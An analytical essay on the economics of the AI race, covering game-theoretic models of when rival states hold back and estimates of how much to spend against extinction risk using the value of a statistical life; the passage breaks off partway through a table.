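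The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who rejects most AI safety arguments. Ash had claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, because a country that keeps to a treaty cannot counter a rival that secretly builds an aligned superintelligence. Under the formula, the threshold is near 50 per cent only for someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as winning is good.

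The formula for p* does not include the harm of losing the race, because it compares building alone with nobody building, and no rival wins in either case. Ash's worry about a secret project is a doubt about whether the rival will hold back, so it affects how much trust an agreement needs.

At the same 15 per cent risk, the loss needed to make mutual restraint stable differs considerably between models. D must exceed 5.7 times the prize in the post, but only 1.6 times for Roussel and colleagues' equal states, and twice the prize in the two-country game where a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating a fast one. Much of the difference comes from whether restraint means giving up the prize. If both countries merely slow down, one of them still wins it, so each already expects half of V and has less to gain by breaking away. Under a complete ban neither country wins the prize, so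 D must be larger to keep the ban stable.

A commenter on the post objected that the prize could be at least as large as the loss. Extinction "just kills everyone", while winning could mean using all the resources humanity can reach, including those in space, to serve the winner's values. If this is right, the break-even risk would return to 50 per cent or above.

The answer depends on what would happen after a pause, as the commenter partly recognised. Suppose a country that pauses now would still have a 90 per cent chance of the same vast future later. Winning now would then add only 10 per cent of that future's value, while extinction would destroy 90 per cent of it. D is again 9 times V, so the break-even risk is 10 per cent, however vast the future is. The objection is stronger if a pause would mean giving up the technology for good.

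The commenter also argued that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. An elderly leader might lose the entire prize in a 20-year pause, even if the country lost very little. The post's author replied that government leaders do not usually take life extension into account, though the heads of AI laboratories might.

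According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two of those heads, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more for an AI takeover, and a third, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, has called the risk "probably non-negligible". The author concludes that, by their own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. That follows only for those whose estimate is above p*, and an estimate of 10 per cent is above p* only if the loss is more than 9 times the prize.

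### How much trust restraint needs

Two years earlier, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had made a similar argument in words in *The Manhattan Trap*. They started from the usual case for an American superintelligence project, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argued that the first assumption makes the loss large as well as the prize, because a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control.

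Racing for a decisive advantage may also make the shared loss more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden leap would leave little time to develop methods of control. The prospect of one could also provoke a rival into attacking data centres before the project was finished, so they count war between great powers as a further danger of racing. They also expect the prize to be smaller than it looks, because even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people so much power at home that liberal democracy might not survive.

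They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a coordination game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish competitor.

Katzke and Futerman claim that any non-negligible chance of catastrophe is enough to make both states prefer not to build. The break-even formula shows that this is too strong. If the loss is 9 times the prize, a state would still gain by building alone at a 5 per cent risk, which is far from negligible. Their conclusion also relies on the assumption that states seek security rather than dominance. Such a state has little to gain from superintelligence once it is sure that no rival is building one, so V is small and p* is low. V would be much larger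 for a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

Even security-seeking states may race if they distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. Because the United States regards these outcomes as equally bad, it builds. It would hold back if extinction were more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance and a Chinese project were certain to stay under control.

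The amount of trust required falls as the loss grows. Katzke and Futerman state this in general terms, and the payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* make it possible to calculate. A side does better by holding back if its confidence that the rival will do the same is above

(1 − p)V ÷ pD

If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the loss is 9 times the prize, holding back is as good as building only if a side is certain that its rival will hold back too. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent when the loss is 18 times the prize, and to 9 per cent when it is 99 times. With a large enough loss, even a small chance that the rival will hold back is a reason to do the same. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in all three cases, because a side that is sure its rival will build does better by building too.

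This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could support a treaty even if they were far from perfect. Training a superintelligence would probably require huge data centres, which satellites and other national intelligence systems could easily detect. They accept that cheaper or more dispersed training methods would make control harder.

### Whose estimate of the loss counts

A country's choice depends on the loss its leaders expect, which may be very different from the loss that would occur. Suppose that extinction were 1,000 times as bad as winning is good, but both governments believed that the ratio was 1. Under the formula for p*, each would expect to gain from building alone at any risk below 50 per cent, whereas the true ratio would put the limit at about 0.1 per cent. An economist using such a model to predict choices therefore needs an estimate of what leaders believe.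 A better calculation of the loss from extinction improves the prediction only if the leaders accept it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived loss is rising. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a poll from the same year in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have since set up. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to serving states' own interests than most people assume.

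This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show whether p or D has risen, and it doesn't cover the prize. Governments may have come to value winning more over the same period. Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in AI. If the perceived prize has grown as fast as the perceived loss, the ratio between them is unchanged, and so is the break-even risk.

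Two governments may also disagree about the risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see them the same way, and list differing perceptions as a subject for future work. This assumption could change the outcome. In the example with a switch at 2, suppose that Country 1 puts the shared cost at 3 and Country 2 puts it at 1. Country 2 then prefers to go fast whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 would be careful if it expected Country 2 to be careful too, but if it knows Country 2's estimate, it expects a fast rival and goes fast as well.

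Inspections would not solve this problem, because Country 2 is not racing out of fear that its rival will cheat. Country 1 would do better to share its evidence of the danger, because convincing Country 2 that the cost is above 2 would make mutual care stable. It could also offer a larger share of the benefits. If each country could count on a runner-up payoff of more than 10 instead of 5, even a government that put the cost at 1 would have no reason to race.

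## The view that a shared loss drops out of the decision to race

Tan disputes the idea that a large enough shared loss will deter competitors from racing. In his model, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, a catastrophe costs both competitors D, as in the RAND game, but D does not affect the point at which they deploy their AI. They would race in the same way whether the disaster would kill everyone or cost them a year's income.

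### Leading or following

Two states are developing artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy it is the leader, the other is the follower, and deployment ends the game. The leader pays an investment cost, I. With probability 1 − p the AI works as intended and produces a gain of V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability p it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

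- Leader: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I
- Follower: S(1 − p)V − pD

Tan expects S to be close to zero because he thinks the first state with such an AI would dominate the other militarily, politically and economically.

Each state wants to lead when the leader's payoff is the larger of the two. The expected loss, pD, is in both payoffs, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The payoffs are equal when

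V = I ÷ ((1 − 2S)(1 − p))

Above this value, the preemption threshold, each state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. Tan calls the disappearance of D the "cancellation effect". It arises because the follower also suffers if the leader's AI goes wrong. In most research on investment under uncertainty, a firm that waits avoids the cost of a failed project, which is often a good reason to wait. In Tan's model, the follower saves the investment cost but still bears the much larger loss from a catastrophe.

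The result depends neither on how patient the states are nor on how V changes over time, although Tan lets V fluctuate randomly, as share prices do in financial models. The threshold comes from comparing two payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research.

### Three thresholds

A state can prefer leading to following and still expect to lose by deploying. For deployment to be worth its expected cost, the leader's payoff must be above zero, which requires V to be above

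(I + pD) ÷ ((1 − S)(1 − p))

Tan calls this the survival threshold. A social planner adds the two payoffs together and gets (1 − p)V − 2pD − I. The follower's share drops out, because it only moves part of the gain from one state to the other, but the loss now counts twice. The planner would deploy only if V were above

(I + 2pD) ÷ (1 − p)

If the follower gets nothing, the investment is 1 and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of working as intended, the thresholds for V are:

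| Threshold | What it means | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Leading is better than following | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Survival | Deployment is worth its expected cost to the leader | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Social planner | Deployment is worth its expected cost to both states together | 6.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 3 and D is 10, the leader expects 2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6, while the follower expects −2. A state that is sure its rival is about to deploy would rather lose 0.6 than 2, so it deploys first. When D is 100, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25, which is ten times as wide as when D is 10.

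The race explains only part of the gap between the preemption threshold and the planner's. At a D of 100 and a V of 40, even a state with no rival would deploy, because it would count its own loss and ignore the other state's. Of the 50 points between the lowest and highest thresholds, 25 come from the race and 25 from ignoring the other state's loss.

Two of Tan's formal statements don't follow from his thresholds. His Proposition 2 gives the condition for a suicide region to exist as

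D > ((1 − 2S)(1 − p)V − I) ÷ p

Neither threshold depends on V, so the condition for a gap between them cannot depend on V either. Comparing the two formulas directly gives

D > (S × I) ÷ ((1 − 2S)p)

for any S below one half. If the follower gets nothing, every positive D creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a quarter of the gain, D has to be above 2.5 in the example. When S is zero, Tan's condition answers a different question, which is whether a particular V lies below the survival threshold. For a V of 3, that happens when D is above 7.

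Proposition 3 has a sign error, but Tan's conclusion that the region widens as D rises is correct. He measures the region as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold and claims that this difference rises with D. That difference is negative and falls as D rises. The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, which rises by p ÷ ((1 − S)(1 − p)) for each unit of D, or 0.25 in the example.

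A larger D widens the region but leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25, so no state deploys any sooner, but more deployments become losing bets. Tan sees his result reflected in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up while researchers were warning about extinction. The same pattern would appear if governments did not believe the warnings, or if they had come to expect more from winning.

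### Nuclear deterrence and warning shots

Tan contrasts his result with nuclear deterrence, where a larger disaster does make each side more cautious. A state considering a first strike compares it with peace, because a rival that fears retaliation will not attack. Waiting therefore has a payoff of zero. If a successful strike brings V and a failed one costs D, the state strikes only when V is above

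(I + pD) ÷ (1 − p)

This is the survival threshold with S at zero, so the figures are again 3.75 and 26.25. The threshold rises further if the rival's missiles are well protected, because a first strike is then likely to fail. When D is 100, cutting the chance of success from 80 to 10 per cent raises the threshold from 26.25 to 910.

Tan's formulas for the two rivalries differ only in what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case he assumes that its rival will also wait, and in the AI case that its rival will deploy. His reason is that a state that has lost the AI race may be unable to retaliate. Even so, the contrast depends on what each side expects the other to do, not simply on the fact that both would suffer. A government certain of an imminent nuclear attack would also have little reason to be deterred by the horror of nuclear war.

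Because D cancels out, Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that humanity survives, would slow the race. His examples are a financial crash set off by a trading system, an AI that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid, and terrorists who use an open model to make a new pathogen. Such an event might convince governments that D is larger than they had thought, but the preemption threshold does not depend on D. Tan allows an exception for an accident bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, by making developers liable or sharing the prize.

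This argument covers only one of the lessons that governments might draw from an accident. They might also raise their estimate of p, which does affect the preemption threshold because a riskier AI is less likely to deliver the prize. If they revised p from 20 to 60 per cent, the preemption threshold would double from 1.25 to 2.5, a modest restraint compared with the rise in the survival threshold from 26.25 to 152.5 at a D of 100. An accident that both governments had watched could also persuade each that the other was now frightened enough to wait. Tan's equations leave out this change in expectations because they treat the rival's deployment as given.

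### When each side thinks itself safer

Tan's basic model assumes that the risk is the same whichever state deploys. He then considers a state that believes its own AI to be safer than its rival's. Let p₁ be the risk it sees in its own deployment and p₂ the higher risk it sees in its rival's. If the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes

(I − (p₂ − p₁)D) ÷ (1 − p₁)

D is back in the formula, but a larger D now makes the state more willing to deploy, the opposite of what advocates of caution would hope for. Suppose the state puts its own risk at 20 per cent and its rival's at 30. The threshold is 1.25 if D is zero, 0.625 if D is 5, and zero if D is 10. At that point the state would deploy an AI from which it expected no gain, merely to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this additional motive, (p₂ − p₁)D, the "saviour premium", and where it applies,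 a warning shot would speed up the race.

Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. He says Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and he notes that Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to less truthful systems. He also cites the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI led by a democratic United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's claim is mainly about who would hold power, a different motive from preventing an accident.

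Tan's equations include no loss for being beaten by an authoritarian rival, even though he describes it as a loss of sovereignty. When S is zero, a follower whose rival succeeds gets zero, the same as if nobody had built the AI. If the follower lost an amount H, the preemption threshold in the basic model would fall by H. A state that feared defeat would then deploy even sooner, and D would still cancel out.

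The saviour premium can speed up both states only if each thinks it is the safer one, and at least one of them must then be wrong. If they agreed on which was safer, a larger D would restrain the riskier one. For a state that put its own risk at 30 per cent and its rival's at 20, the threshold would rise from 2.9 at a D of 10 to 15.7 at a D of 100. Independent tests that both sides accepted could therefore make the loss a reason for the riskier state to hold back. Agreement may be hard to reach, though, and some of the states' confidence may reflect real differences in safety. Tan suggests that states which invest different amounts in safety research would end up with different risks.

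### Why the RAND model gives a different answer

Abraham and colleagues found that mutual care becomes stable once the shared cost is large enough, which seems to contradict Tan. The conflict disappears if the states in Tan's model can choose between deploying and waiting. Suppose that if both deploy, chance decides which of them leads and only the leader pays for the investment. If both wait, each gets zero. With V at 3, D at 10 and the other figures as before, the expected payoffs are:

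| | State 2 waits | State 2 deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 waits** | 0, 0 | −2, −0.6 |
| **State 1 deploys** | −0.6, −2 | −1.3, −1.3 |

If its rival deploys, State 1's payoff is 0.7 higher when it deploys too, and the difference would still be 0.7 if D were 100. If its rival waits, deploying lowers State 1's payoff by 0.6, and would lower it by 18.6 if D were 100. Both states deploying and both states waiting are equilibria. This is the coordination game from the RAND model, where the shared loss also cancels only when the rival goes fast. If D fell below 7, deploying alone would raise a state's payoff and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

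Tan's preemption threshold applies when the rival deploys, and his survival threshold applies when it waits. Between the two, each state's best choice is to copy the other, so the suicide region is the range of values in which mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable. Tan treats the region's growth with D as harmful, and it is if the states are already stuck in the worse equilibrium. But the growth also means that restraint can remain stable with a larger prize. A state gains by breaking away from mutual waiting when V is above 3.75 if D is 10, but only when V is above 26.25 if D is 100.

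Tan attributes the difference to timing. He says Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race, when each country can still decide whether to join, while he describes a race already in progress, in which the rival accelerates by default. This describes the two models fairly, but Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, and his equations do not show why a rival with the same payoffs could not wait.

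The cancellation is complete only if a state is certain that its rival will deploy. Let h be the probability that the rival waits. With S at zero, waiting is better than deploying when

h × p × D > ((1 − p)V − I) × (1 + h) ÷ 2

The left side is the expected loss that a state avoids by not being the only one to deploy. The right side is the gain it gives up, after the cancelled part of the loss is removed. With V at 3, h has to be above 54 per cent when D is 10, but only above 3.6 per cent when D is 100. If the loss is very large, a slight doubt about whether the rival will deploy is enough to make the loss affect the decision again.

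In Tan's defence, the calculation above assumes that two states which both wait will go on waiting, but a rival that waits today can still deploy tomorrow. If the rival is only pausing, holding back brings a smaller benefit, though still some, because p falls in Tan's model as safety research continues. If the research lasted about 43 per cent longer than it took to bring p down to 20 per cent, p would fall to 10 per cent. If both states deployed then instead of now, each would expect −0.15 instead of −1.3 at a D of 10, and −9.15 instead of −19.3 at a D of 100, ignoring discounting and any change in V. Joint delay is worth more when D is larger, but neither state can bring it about alone.

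Tan accepts a version of this point when he discusses inspections. He writes that if monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the preemption threshold and use the survival threshold instead. The loss would then count in full. He expects this to change when the rivals get close to deployment, because a state that sees its competitor about to win may rush out an unsafe system. On this view, D matters early in a race but stops mattering near the end, when the risk is most immediate.

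### The assumptions behind the cancellation

D cancels exactly only under three conditions. The rival must be certain to deploy, its deployment must be as risky as the state's own, and a catastrophe must cost the state the same whichever of them causes it. Relaxing each condition in turn changes the value of V at which a state deploys:

| Assumption | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
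| The rival will wait if the state waits | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| The rival's risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent if the state drops out | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Causing the catastrophe costs a state 10 per cent more than suffering it | 1.5 | 3.75 |

The first condition is more plausible when there are more competitors. Tan points out that the loss still cancels between any two members of a larger group, but a larger group makes it less likely that everyone will hold back. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35 per cent.

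The second condition fails if slowing down reduces the danger even when the rival carries on. A rival that no longer feels pursued might take more care. The leading developer may also be the main source of risk, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the hazard depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The slower firm's expected profits are 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, only 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would expect if it raced on. The loss is small because the slowdown brings a period of safety that partly makes up for the lost lead. The effective hazard in this example is 0.9. If it were above 1, a brief slowdown would raise the firm's expected profits even if the rival never slowed.

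The third condition does not require D to be the same for both players, although Tan lists that assumption as a limitation. Each state compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower, so the loss drops out even if one state has far more to lose than the other. The cancellation is weaker if a state suffers more from a disaster it causes itself than from one its rival causes. That is presumably not the case for human extinction, but a smaller accident might damage the developer's own country first or expose it to blame and retaliation.

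### What laboratory leaders say they would do

The conduct of AI companies gives Tan some support. He cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI, after its two leaders resigned. He also cites writers who call safety testing an "alignment tax" because it slows developers down. This is good evidence that competition puts pressure on safety. But it can't show whether the companies would still race if they expected others to stop, because they would behave the same way in a prisoner's dilemma and in the worse equilibrium of a coordination game.

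At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei also favoured a slowdown, but he doubted that anyone could arrange "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Altman, Hassabis and Musk were among those who backed Amodei's call for pacing in September.

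Commentators disagree about which game these remarks describe. Transformer concludes that the executives are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh take the remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. Firms in their model behave this way when the risk is high, and Fudenberg and Koh describe the problem in that case as coordination instead of competition.

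The remarks fit both interpretations. In the RAND example from the previous section, any shared cost above zero makes a country prefer mutual care to mutual speed, but only a cost above 2 keeps it from cheating. An executive who thinks the cost is 1 could honestly say that a joint pause would be better for the world and still plan to break it. To tell the two games apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether the company would keep to a pause if it could secretly resume work while its rivals stayed paused. A reassuring answer would still be weak evidence, because the speaker would give up nothing by offering it.

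Executives have other reasons to favour a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh report critics' warning that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbent firms and their profits. A pause that froze the current ranking would suit the leading firm even if the firm thought the technology was safe. A chief executive who sincerely wants to slow down may also face investors or a government with different priorities.

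The statements are more informative about what the speakers expect from their rivals. In a remark quoted by the podcast The AI Daily Brief, Amodei said his company could not slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. These statements are close to Tan's assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless. They are evidence of what an American executive believes about foreign competitors, but not of whether those competitors would refuse to stop.

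The remarks suggest that Tan's assumption fits the leaders' expectations about rivals abroad better than it fits their stated preferences. Those expectations and preferences are compatible, because people can want everyone to stop and still race if they expect others to continue. The leaders' apparent belief that they are safer than their competitors fits less well with the claim that D cancels out. If they hold that belief and expect their rivals to deploy anyway, D affects their decisions by giving them a reason to hurry.

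## Pricing extinction from what people pay to avoid small risks of death

To put D in dollars, economists usually multiply the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of people who would die and treat the product as the loss from extinction.

### From a wage premium to a price for humanity

In an example from Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, workers whose jobs carry a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year earn $600 more than similar workers in safe jobs, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million.

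US agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this kind, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay. Economists also look at what people spend on bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

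At $10 million a life, D is $3.4 quadrillion for the 340 million people in the United States and $80 quadrillion for the world's 8 billion. The second sum is about 700 times the world's annual output, so nobody could pay it. It is meant to be multiplied by small changes in risk. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million, for example, would be worth $80 billion.

Counting years of life instead of deaths gives a lower figure. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post on an online forum, estimates that if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. At $100,000 for a year of healthy life, a value that Shulman and Thornley use as a cross-check, D would be about $25 quadrillion. The post estimates that reducing extinction risk would cost an average of $9,200 per year of life saved, far below $100,000. But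 that estimate depends directly on a guess that spending $1 billion a year would lower the risk over the century from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

### Posner's and Matheny's figures

Richard Posner, a US federal judge and legal scholar, applied this kind of calculation to extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In a talk about the book, reported by the magazine Reason, he priced a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual chance of an attack by at least 1 in 500,000.

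For the extinction of the whole human race, Posner's estimate was smaller, at $600 trillion, according to a hostile review in Mises Daily. Spread over the 6.4 billion or so people then alive, it comes to about $94,000 each, roughly a seventy-fifth of $7 million. One possible reason is Posner's view, described in a review in The Harvard Crimson, that people value their lives less as the risk of death becomes more remote. (A press article reposted by the website Afflictor credits him with $336 quadrillion instead, a figure that uses an estimate of the Earth's future population.)

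The gap between these valuations could change Posner's advice. *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, from Resources for the Future, reports his view that a one-in-many-million chance of a particle accelerator destroying the world did not justify stopping $750 million a year of federal research funding. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) compares annual costs with annual expected losses for tsunamis, and the same comparison is the right one here. If the annual risk is 1 in 10 million and D, the loss from extinction, is $600 trillion, the expected loss is $60 million a year, less than a tenth of the funding. At $7 million a life, it is about $4.5 billion a year, six times the funding. If the research is worth roughly what it costs, Posner's advice holds only at the lower valuation.

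Jason Matheny, an economist, used ordinary VSL figures in a 2007 paper on extinction. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that they would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. At $7 million a life, those budgets would break even by reducing the annual risk of extinction by between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 1.4 million. Posner's $600 trillion figure would justify spending only about $200 million to $400 million for the same reductions.

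### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

The fullest application to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). It begins with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and a 1 per cent risk. Multiplying them gives a willingness to pay of $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US output per head (about $85,000). But the payment protects decades of remaining life. Spread over 20 years, it would be $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of output per head.

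Jones cites Covid-19 as evidence that people will pay on this scale. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. Jones considers 1 per cent a cautious estimate of the risk from AI, because the median researcher in a large survey put it at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

The comparison with Covid-19 shows that large sacrifices are possible, but not that they were the right size. Jones accepts that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the best amount. His earlier model with two colleagues estimated that people would be willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk most of all. A country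 that pays to prevent extinction, however, protects every other country too. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, adds that the deaths and the costs of the response were much better defined for Covid-19 than they are for AI.

In Jones's model, one representative person decides what share of income, s, to spend on reducing the risk in each of the next T years. The catastrophe then either happens or doesn't. Spending more reduces consumption now but improves the person's chance of living out the rest of their life. At the best share, the last dollar spent reduces wellbeing today by as much as it adds to expected wellbeing later.

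The effect of the spending follows an assumed formula:

p = p₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s))

Here p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, p₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. A year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, as Jones notes in slides from August 2025. A second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625 per cent.

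A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million is about 180 times average US consumption of $56,000 a year. Jones reduces this multiple to about 120, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and because the model discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. If half of a 1 per cent risk can be removed, removing it is worth 0.5 per cent of 120, or 60 per cent of a year's income.

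The best spending in the baseline is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
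| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL is $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Halving the value of a statistical life (VSL) has the same effect as halving the risk, because the calculation uses only their product. Spending to reduce the risk is highest when it works moderately well, because spending that works badly isn't worth much and a smaller amount is enough when it works very well.

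Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk between 0 and 2 per cent and a VSL between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. Allowing risks of up to 10 per cent raised the average to 20.7 per cent. The main results count only people alive today, and giving weight to a future population of the same size raised the average from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP, now more than $310 billion a year.

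In a third of the main runs, the best spending was zero. This happens when the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth giving up, which is approximately when

ξ × T × (value of removing the removable risk, in years of income) < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. A fivefold cut in either φ or ξ would also make spending nothing the best policy.

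The weakest part of Jones's model is its assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk, for which he has no data. His simplest calculation assumes that 1 per cent more spending reduces the risk by only 0.01 per cent of its level, and it supports a budget of 1.8 per cent of GDP. In the baseline solution the reduction is 0.275 per cent. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01 per cent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year, a range so wide that it shows how little anyone knows about this. Substantial spending is favoured in 65 per cent of Jones's runs, but that figure is the share of the combinations he chose to try and not the probability that such spending is justified.

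Spending might even increase the danger, which Jones's formula does not allow for. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) observes that many people working on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate purchase. Slower development might cost much more than the safety budget itself.

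### Counting only Americans alive today

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should pay for a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The measures include vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate a 17 per cent risk over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. They then assume that the measures would reduce the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points and value the benefit as follows:

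- A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
- About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive in 2025, which makes their share $517 billion.

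The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations and most of its inputs are cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit to all Americans is more than 20 times the cost.

The assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, however. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds that match the evidence about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 percentage points, the cautious version would no longer pass. It also passes only narrowly if a year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, which gives a benefit of $412 billion to Americans. At $50,000, the full set of measures would fail with the cautious inputs, although Shulman and Thornley think many individual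 measures would still be justified.

Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years, about $3.1 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package achieves three times that reduction for about an eighth of the price. The estimates cover different dangers, so they do not directly contradict each other. In both, the case for more spending rests on the high value of life, not on any agreement about how to make AI safe.

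### Large risks and limited wealth

Jones applies VSL to a risk of 1 per cent, but race models often use risks of 10 or 15 per cent. Multiplying VSL by a risk that large can be badly wrong, because people can't pay more than they have. The compensation they might demand to accept a risk has no such limit.

Jones's formula for wellbeing can show how far apart the two amounts get. Take someone who expects to live for 40 more years and spend $56,000 in each, a total of $2.24 million. A VSL of $10 million is R = 4.46 times that total. Ignoring discounting, the largest share of lifetime spending the person would give up to remove a risk p of immediate death is

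Rp ÷ (1 + Rp)

To accept the same risk, the person would need lifetime spending to rise by a share k ÷ (1 − k), where k is Rp ÷ (1 − p). The amounts are:

| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay | Least the person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 | $106,000 |
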